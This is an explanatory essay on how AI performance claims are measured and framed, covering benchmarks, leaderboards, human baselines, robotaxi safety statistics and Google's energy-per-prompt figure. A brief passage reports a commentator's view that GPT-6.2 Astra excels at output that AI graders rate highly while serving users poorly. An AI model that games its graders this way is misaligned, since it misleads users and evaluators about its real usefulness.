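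Small differences between test runs can decide which model ranks first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced the Chinese company's October 2026 model, put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi first, at 67%. The benchmark has only 66 tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, for a total of 198 attempts, and the gap Moonshot reported would amount to one or two of those.

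A harness may also supply information. In *AstaBench*, a set of tests for AI research assistants, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an agent may outscore others because it can search a better library of papers, even if its model is no more capable than theirs. They therefore gave the agents standard search tools and hid papers published after a fixed date. This is the right design for finding out which agent reasons best, but a scientist who only wants the relevant papers has no reason to mind if an agent wins because of its library.

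Companies usually publish scores at the highest effort setting, which lets a model write more reasoning before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the October index at maximum effort, the best of any model. At low effort it scored 35, a point below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at maximum effort. Running Opus at maximum effort cost about ten times as much per task as running it at low effort. A maximum-effort score is useful to a laboratory studying the limits of what a model can do, but much less useful to a firm that will process a million routine letters at a lower setting.

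### Ceiling and floor

Willison's account of the GPT-6 Astra launch includes a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of taking compiled programs apart to see how they work. If p is a model's chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

A model that succeeded on 70% of single attempts would have a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 24% chance of succeeding on all four. The chance of at least one success is the useful figure when someone can easily check each attempt, as a mathematician with a proof-checking program can. If nobody will look at the output before it goes to a customer, the chance of succeeding every time matters more.

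*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably AI models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They used six answers per question to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

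| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The best and worst models in the table are nearly equal when judged by their best results across repeated tries, but 74 points apart when judged by their worst.

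If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leaders did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Trying again can help a user only with questions the model sometimes gets right.

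These figures don't measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel, mostly older ones, had failed it. Human raters, each trying once, got about 91% of the final original questions right. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models got between 83% and 97% of the question families right every time, so a firm that sends models only text has less to worry about.

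The floor also depends on the effort setting. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points, which would leave it at about 81%, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18, which would leave it at about 74% or lower. The newer model is therefore more reliable than the older one at the highest setting but less reliable at the lowest.

Scorers also have to decide how to treat unfinished jobs and failed connections. AutomationBench-AA, the business-software test that entered the index in September, gives partial credit for unfinished jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on it, but fully completed only 41.6% of tasks without breaking a rule. Partial credit makes sense for an office where a clerk finishes what the software starts. Otherwise, the lower figure is more appropriate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 retries when a provider's service fails to respond.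 This avoids penalizing the model for the provider's failures, but the score then omits outages that a hospital would notice.

### Publishing the best of 27

When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the version is. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

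In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of chatbots, of letting a few large companies privately test many versions of a model at once and withhold the scores they didn't like. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer, and the site turned the votes into ratings. From records of about 2 million of these contests, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

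They also found that the large companies received more of the data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. This data is valuable because it shows what voters ask and prefer. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The organisers had also silently removed 205 of 243 public models, but officially listed only 47. Removals can distort the ratings of the remaining models, because each model's rating depends on its results against other models.

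The Arena's operators rejected the criticism. Ion Stoica, one of its founders, told the news site TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. He invited every company to submit more models, and denied that a company is treated unfairly when a competitor chooses to submit more. His defense has some merit, because picking the best of several drafts is normal in development. Some of the gain from picking will be real, and new votes after release should gradually remove the part that was luck. Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing has legitimate uses. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had felt disadvantaged there.

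But Stoica's reply deals mainly with fairness between companies. Equal access would not solve the problem for someone choosing a chatbot, because if every company hid its failures, the public would see only the scores that companies chose to publish. Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. They also noted that nothing guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard. For a reader who wants to know how good a product is, this may matter more than how many private versions a company tested.

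### Does a test measure what its name promises?

Even a fairly run leaderboard may measure something narrower than people suppose. A vote in the Arena records which answer a visitor preferred. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular there. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the abilities they were meant to test, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

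In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing a detail that the researchers had changed. A correct answer to the familiar version would have looked like reasoning but might only have been recall. Failing one question in a family also only weakly predicted failing its close variants. A score labelled "object counting" may therefore reflect the particular pictures in the test more than a general ability to count. Sound questions are also hard to write. Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found difficult, then threw out 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults.

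Benchmark scores barely reflect some qualities that users care about. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what its user wanted, and reported that most of the feedback was negative. He thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Several tests in Artificial Analysis' index use AI graders, although the firm uses models from three companies to judge its main office-work test. Mowshowitz's account is one commentator's reading of other users' opinions, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Still, he quotes a message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

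Long before these models existed, researchers were pursuing higher scores without saying why. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and recorded which values each one appealed to. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in an early version of the study, 87% of the papers appealed to performance. Only 15% justified the work by linking it to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harm. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) draws on this analysis to argue that accuracy and efficiency look purely technical but are not politically neutral.

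Specialists who share a purpose may not need to state it, but people with other purposes also use the measures in a field's most cited papers. Later work has not settled how common leaving the purpose unstated is today. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended the search for values across computer science and over time, but it covered only abstracts, where authors have little room to justify anything.

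### A lower score on purpose

Moonshot wanted to reduce its model's hacking ability, an objective that called for a lower score. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Baptista (2026) noted in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot announced the reduction amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

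OpenAI had presented its 100% on ExploitBench as an achievement. OpenAI runs Astra on its own computers and can refuse a request or close an account, but Moonshot cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. For a company that wants to limit misuse of a model it cannot recall, a lower score on a hacking test is better, though a security team looking for holes in its own network would prefer a higher one. The cut did not directly lower Moonshot's score on Artificial Analysis' index, which contains no hacking test.

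It is hard to say how much Moonshot AI improved safety by leaving out the hacking material. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing hacking skill back in. Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro was better at coding than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which may help an attacker even without that material.

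## What is the AI system being compared with?

Whoever claims that a system is better usually chooses the baseline too. Six baselines are common, and they answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| An older version of the same system | Has the maker improved its product? |
| A rival's system at default settings | Which product suits a buyer who will adjust neither? |
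| The best method without AI | Does the job need AI at all? |
| An average person | What changes if the system replaces the people who do the work now? |
| An expert working unaided | Does the system know or reason more than a specialist does? |
| An expert with the usual tools and colleagues | Would the system improve on the best service people can get today? |

More than one comparison can be sensible. Google compared its system with an older version when it reported a year's fall in energy per prompt, and trials of AI at work use a control group of people who do the job without it. But hospital managers who read "better than doctors" probably think of doctors who can consult reference books and colleagues, and the test may have used doctors who had neither.

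### Weak baselines in fluid mechanics

Identifying the best method without AI can be hard because it takes expertise in the older field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined research on equations that describe fluids, which engineers solve to predict, for example, how air flows round a wing. Standard programs divide space into a grid and calculate approximate values on it. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

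McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard program. The network won in 76, lost in four, and had mixed results in two. They judged that 60 of the 76 wins (79%) were against a weak baseline, because the comparison broke at least one of two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. The second is to use a standard method that is efficient for the equation being solved.

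Speeds should be compared at equal accuracy. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds on a fine grid with an error of 0.1%, while a network takes one second with an error of 2%. The network looks 100 times faster. But if the standard program can also reach a 2% error on a coarse grid in half a second, the network is half as fast at that accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim pointed out that anyone who ignores this rule could "show" that a method is far faster than itself.

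They then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One claimed speedup fell from 1,000 times to seven times, and another network went from 24 times faster than the standard method to ten times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known articles rather than a random sample, and two specialists made all the judgments, although they gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They blamed incentives and a lack of expertise in numerical methods more than dishonesty.

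Authors also tended not to mention speed when their networks were slower than standard programs. McGreivy and Hakim found that 80% of the 76 articles whose networks beat standard programs mentioned speed or the computation required in the abstract, compared with only 8% of 60 articles on a type of network that specialists know to be slower.

The search for articles ended in April 2023, so the 79% describes the early years of this research and may not be true of newer solvers. The two rules still hold, and they apply equally to a new language model that its makers have tuned for weeks and then compared with an untuned rival.

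### Which people, and under what conditions?

A human baseline depends on who the people are, how long they have, what they may look up and how motivated they are. A volunteer hurrying through a hundred questions will probably do worse than a professional whose fee depends on the result.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that a developer with a human baseline disclose details including how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from that spring against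 the standard. All three gave some of the recommended details about their evaluations, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

Reports on ordinary benchmarks give even less detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a popular toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those had a stated time limit. For the other 48, a reader who learns that a model beat the human score can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per picture.

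### Microsoft's diagnostic system and its 21 doctors

Disclosing the conditions doesn't make a baseline suitable for every purpose. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft described their conditions in detail. They reported that the company's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors while spending 20% less on visits and tests.

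"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and makes up plausible results for tests that the original report did not mention. Another model grades the diagnosis. MAI-DxO is a harness that has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom objects to wasteful tests.

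| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 with a minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cost is $300 for each visit plus the price of the tests at one large American health system. It leaves out expenses such as doctors' time for writing up results and patients' travel. MAI-DxO was cheaper than the physicians only at its low-cost setting. At its most accurate, it cost 2.4 times as much.

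Seventeen of the physicians were in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone through a text chat and spent about 12 minutes on each case. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. It said a search might turn up the answer, because the journal's cases are online. It also said some search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the study would have tested other companies' AI along with the doctors.

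These are good reasons if the aim is to find out what a generalist can work out unaided, and the result is convincing on that question. Even the best physician got only 41% right, less than GPT-4o, a much older model than those now on sale. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores in the table cover all 304. This difference did not favor the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56.

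A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs a different comparison. The journal selects cases because they are hard and instructive, and a family doctor faced with one would normally refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this, and asked whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital's whole team. A team seems the better choice for a hospital, and a study could block the case reports themselves while letting doctors use textbooks and consult colleagues. A better study would give half the doctors MAI-DxO and test whether they diagnose more patients correctly than the other half. It should also include some patients with nothing seriously wrong. The 304 cases had none, so nobody knows how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease.

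With no budget limit, Microsoft's harness raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the advantage over the doctors therefore came from o3 itself, and the harness mainly saved money. The 70% saving over o3 was also relative to an easy baseline, because the minimal prompt instructed o3 to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention their cost.

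### A freelancer's finished work as the standard

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used work that professionals had already completed, so they didn't have to test people. They bought the work or got permission to use it, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each of the 240 projects has a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished product, such as an architectural drawing, an animation or a soundtrack. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

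An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority says yes. In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, reached 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

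That is very fast progress on work that people paid for. But the index defines success by the professional's product, so the human baseline is 100% by definition, and the rate is easy to misread as a comparison with a measured human score. A second freelancer given the same brief might also fall short quite often, but the index doesn't measure this.

Nor is 41.3% of the projects the same as 41.3% of their value. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025 but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it tended to succeed on cheaper ones. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings separately, with a quantity they call autoflation:

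autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost for each project) / (sum of the human costs)

The sum in the numerator uses the AI agent's cost for each project it completes for less than the human did, and the human's cost for every other project. The formula leaves out what a client spends on failed AI attempts and on finding out that they failed.

Suppose every project costs $200 from a freelancer and $10 from an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time. Autoflation is then 39%. A client who doesn't know in advance which projects the agent can do must pay for an attempt at each one, pay someone to check the result, and hire a freelancer for the 58.7% that fail. If checking costs $30, the average project costs $10 + $30 + 0.587 × $200, or about $157, which is a saving of 21%. If checking costs more than about $73, it is cheaper to hire a freelancer for every project and not use the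 agent.

Checking may well take a client longer than it took the evaluators, who averaged 11.4 minutes with a successful example to compare against. A client has only the brief. The agents also worked without supervision, so the score doesn't measure how many failures a few words of correction would fix. And the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, which is much of the work people are paid for.

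### Is automated driving safer than people?

Companies that make automated cars use a familiar baseline, the human driver, but drivers crash at very different rates depending on the road, the car and what counts as a crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives while the owner watches the road. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, the company now advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That is about 89% fewer, so the two companies' claims sound similar.

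Waymo tries to compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads. Its baseline comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Matching the location has a large effect on the result, since by Waymo's benchmarks human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the one for Phoenix.

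Tesla compares FSD with a national average. Tesla explains that federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way its own data do, so it assumes that the average American's crashes are split between the two in the same proportion as those of manually driven Teslas. The overall comparison doesn't adjust for where people use FSD, which is mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose that drivers have 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.8 on other roads. Software exactly as safe as these drivers on each type of road would seem 29% safer overall if it drove 60% of its miles on highways and they drove 30% of theirs there. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven on other roads rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, which would make FSD's average look worse even if the software had not changed.

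Tesla's European figures also vary by road type. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reported in July that Tesla put FSD at 8.5 times safer than manual driving on highways but about 2.8 times safer elsewhere. The highway figure needs particular caution because FSD had no major collisions there in 41.9 million kilometres, and nobody can calculate a ratio from zero crashes without a further assumption.

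The age and equipment of the car also matter. In an investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), Reuters noted that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and that newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking. Early in 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gave figures that show how much the choice of car changes the result. Teslas using FSD travelled 5.3 million miles per major collision.

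| Baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average American vehicle, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

Comparing Waymo only with drivers of newer cars makes less difference to its result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of latest-generation cars.

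Tesla's definition of a crash is a more serious problem. Tesla counted FSD crashes in which an airbag went off and compared them with federal figures for tow-away crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher who redid the calculation for Reuters, found that using airbag crashes on both sides reduced an earlier claim of "10 times" to about three. A similar correction would reduce the table's figure of 8.0 to about 2.4, the same as the figure for the comparison with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

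Tesla replies that towed crashes are the closest federal category to its own. But in a June 2026 letter to the road-safety regulator, Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected that the federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla also says that the national average only reinforces the comparison within its fleet, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid. It is right about this, and it would have been wiser to advertise that comparison.

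Waymo's results also depend on definitions. Its reduction in airbag crashes is 82% if an airbag in any vehicle counts, but 95% if only airbags in its own cars count. Waymo uses the lower figure as its headline. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

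Critics of an AI system can also compare counts that use different definitions. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed once every 57,000 miles, about four times the rate Tesla gives for the average driver, which is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. But operators of driverless fleets must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of every vehicle involved by less than one mile per hour. Few human drivers would report such a bump, so a raw count makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

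Even the comparison among Teslas doesn't separate the software's driving from the human's. Tesla's *Article 39* document reports between 40% and 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. According to EVwire, the smallest reduction was on local streets. A person supervises FSD the whole time and chooses when to switch it on, so some of the reduction may come from drivers who take over when the road gets difficult. After a driver takes over, Tesla counts a crash in FSD's total only if it happens within five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. The figures support the claim that an attentive owner with FSD crashes less than one without it, though by an uncertain amount, but they don't show how the software would drive alone.

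Waymo's cars do drive alone, but Waymo compares them with an average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this baseline as the status quo, and it is the right one for a city that wants to know how robotaxis will affect its number of injuries. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home would want a comparison with other sober, careful drivers. Waymo says it can't produce a crash rate for them, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent human one. Waymo's benchmarks don't adjust for the time of day, for instance, so he has a point about equivalence, but such errors could be quite large without cancelling out an 82% reduction.

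Outsiders can also check much of Waymo's work. Its researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company releases its mileage by area and the identifying numbers of its crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, which requires no mileage data, and its results fit Waymo's finding of especially large reductions at intersections. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret, and the federal regulator does not require carmakers to report how many miles their automated systems drive, so outsiders cannot recalculate Tesla's crash rates from public records.

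## What does a figure for energy per prompt count?

Outsiders can rarely measure how much energy an AI company uses to answer a question, because the meters are in the company's own data centres. In August 2025, Google used data from its meters to report that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about what a television uses in nine seconds. It put emissions at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide, and water use at 0.26 millilitres, or five drops. Google also reported that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

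MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy* called Google's estimate the most transparent yet from a big technology company with a popular AI product. But two researchers whose earlier work Google had cited told The Verge that the estimate was misleading. Both judgments have some merit, because Google explained its method in enough detail for critics to work out what it had omitted.

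### From the meter to 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, start from the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini. Each machine has accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, and a host computer with an ordinary processor and memory. The calculation is

energy per prompt = (sum of P × t × PUE over all machines and hours) / Q

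where P is a machine's average power, t is the time it spends assigned to a Gemini model, and Q is the number of prompts. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 9%. The total also covers the smaller models that sort prompts and rank answers behind the scenes.

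Elsworth and colleagues find the components by subtracting the overhead and the energy that machines use while idle, then dividing the rest between the accelerators and the host in proportion to the power each draws. They do this for the whole fleet and for the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| Component | Whole fleet (Wh) | Most efficient data centres (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
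| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Google keeps some machines idle to handle a surge in traffic or a breakdown. A benchmark on a single busy machine leaves out these idle machines, and many earlier studies counted little besides the accelerators. To imitate those studies, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the energy used by accelerators in the most efficient data centres and got 0.10 Wh per prompt.

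The 0.10 Wh figure reflects both a narrower boundary and the choice of data centres, though *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), a blog post by two of the paper's authors, presents it as the result of counting only active chips. Across the fleet, the accelerators alone use 0.14 Wh per prompt, so the narrower boundary accounts for 0.10 Wh of the difference between the two totals, and the choice of data centres accounts for the other 0.04 Wh.

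How busy the chips are can affect the figure more than the measurement boundary does. Elsworth and colleagues note that two ways of measuring Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Some tests process one prompt at a time to make models easier to compare, while a company's servers process many at once and divide the energy among those prompts.

Google left out users' phones and laptops and the networks outside its data centres, because it doesn't control them. It judged the energy used by networks inside the data centres to be negligible, without giving a number. It also left training for future work, although it does control that, and training could add a lot to the figure. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists a figure of 3,500 megawatt-hours for the main stage of training Meta's Llama 4 Scout. If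 a model that took that much energy to train answered 10 billion prompts over its lifetime, each prompt's share would be 0.35 Wh, more than Google's figure for answering one. Over 100 billion prompts, the share would be 0.035 Wh.

### Google's median prompt

To get its figure for the "median prompt", Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and counted through their prompts until it reached the halfway point. The published figure is the average for the model that served the prompt at that point. Google did not rank individual prompts by energy use and measure the middle one, as the term "median prompt" suggests.

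Small changes in the mix of models can therefore change the figure a lot. Suppose a company has a small model that uses 0.1 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 1 Wh. If the large model serves 52% of prompts, the median by this method is 1 Wh. If its share falls to 48%, the median is 0.1 Wh, a tenfold improvement, although the energy used for the same number of prompts falls by only 6%. The large model's energy use could then double without changing the median, because the small model would still serve the middle prompt.

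Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts, such as those with very many tokens, use a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers vary a lot over time, so a mean would fluctuate and reflect few people's use. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, accepts this reasoning but would like Google to publish percentiles and energy per token, because the median could hide the heaviest loads. He also notes that Google never defines "prompt" precisely. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's water use, faulted the company for not disclosing the prompts' length.

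The median is useful to someone who wonders whether an ordinary question to Gemini uses much electricity, but a grid planner needs the mean, because total energy use is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. Google could publish a mean without any new measurements, since its method already requires the energy and the number of prompts for every model.

Neither number would cover the heavier uses of Gemini, because the study omits work such as document analysis, image generation and live video, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out. A Google representative told reporters that the paper was a place to start, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

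### The 33-fold fall

Google attributes a 23-fold fall in energy per prompt to better models and a 1.4-fold fall to machines that spend more of their time working. The product is about 32, which matches the claimed 33 allowing for rounding. The claimed fall from May 2024 to May 2025 implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh at the start.

"Better models" could mean that Google made each model use less energy, or that it moved most users to smaller ones. Elsworth and colleagues mention both kinds of change: designs that activate only part of a model for each token, and distillation, which uses a large model to train a small one. The 23-fold figure doesn't separate them, and because of how Google finds its median, a shift of users between models could account for a good part of it.

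A person who gets an equally good answer from a smaller model loses nothing by the switch. Vahdat and Dean say that energy fell while Gemini was "delivering higher quality responses". That is plausible, because AI models improved a lot that year, but neither the blog post nor the paper reports a test of the old and new systems on the same questions. Such a test would need a sample of real prompts from both years, including the long ones, and graders who did not know which system wrote each answer. Google could then calculate the energy each system used per resolved question, which would be a better functional unit than the prompt.

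Measuring energy per settled question instead of per prompt could make the reduction smaller or larger. If people in 2025 needed two prompts to settle a question that took one in 2024, the energy per settled question would have fallen only about 16-fold. If better answers had halved the number of prompts, it would have fallen 66-fold.

Vahdat and Dean say in a footnote that no independent party has verified the comparison. In 2026, Google still relied on the same two months and gave a similar warning.

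### Two ways to count carbon

Most of a prompt's emissions come from generating the electricity it uses, and companies count these in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where the data centres are. The market-based method credits a company for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even though its computers draw power from the same grid as its neighbours.

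Google used only the market-based method for its prompt figures. But Elsworth and colleagues also give the location-based factor, so a reader can recompute the result. In 2024, Google's electricity caused 345 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 grams after the credit for clean power. A prompt uses 0.00024 kilowatt-hours, so

market-based: 0.00024 × 94 = 0.023 grams

location-based: 0.00024 × 345 = 0.083 grams

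Making the hardware and some smaller sources add 0.010 grams in both cases. The total is 0.033 grams by the market-based method and 0.093 grams by the location-based one, nearly three times as much.

The method also affects the reported improvement over the year. Google reports that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, more than energy did, partly because its market-based emissions factor dropped from 135 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. The location-based factor dropped only from 366 to 345, and using it gives a fall in emissions per prompt of about 35-fold.

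Calma covered the study for The Verge in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam who studies the energy use of data centres, told Calma that Google should also have given the location-based figure. They pointed to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the international standard for corporate carbon accounting. Ren called location-based emissions "the groundtruth".

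Location-based figures have some weaknesses too. They give a company almost no credit for a wind farm that exists only because the company promised to buy its power. They are also averages, so they don't show which power station generates more when someone sends another prompt. The average can be too low for some places. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues found in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) that the electricity used by 403 very large American data centres, belonging to many companies, had a carbon intensity 52% above the national average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that intensity, the electricity for Google's median prompt would cause about 0.13 grams of emissions.

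But market-based figures can count the same clean electricity twice. If Google buys the rights to a wind farm's clean power, other customers on that grid should leave that power out of the grid average they use. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, a limited review of the environmental data that Google's parent company, Alphabet, published for 2025, notes that the numbers needed for this correction are available only for Europe.

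According to the same document, Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy in 2025 were 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million after counting its clean-energy purchases. The location-based figure was 15 times the other in North America but only 1.2 times in Asia and the Pacific, so using one global emissions factor for every prompt hides the difference between regions.

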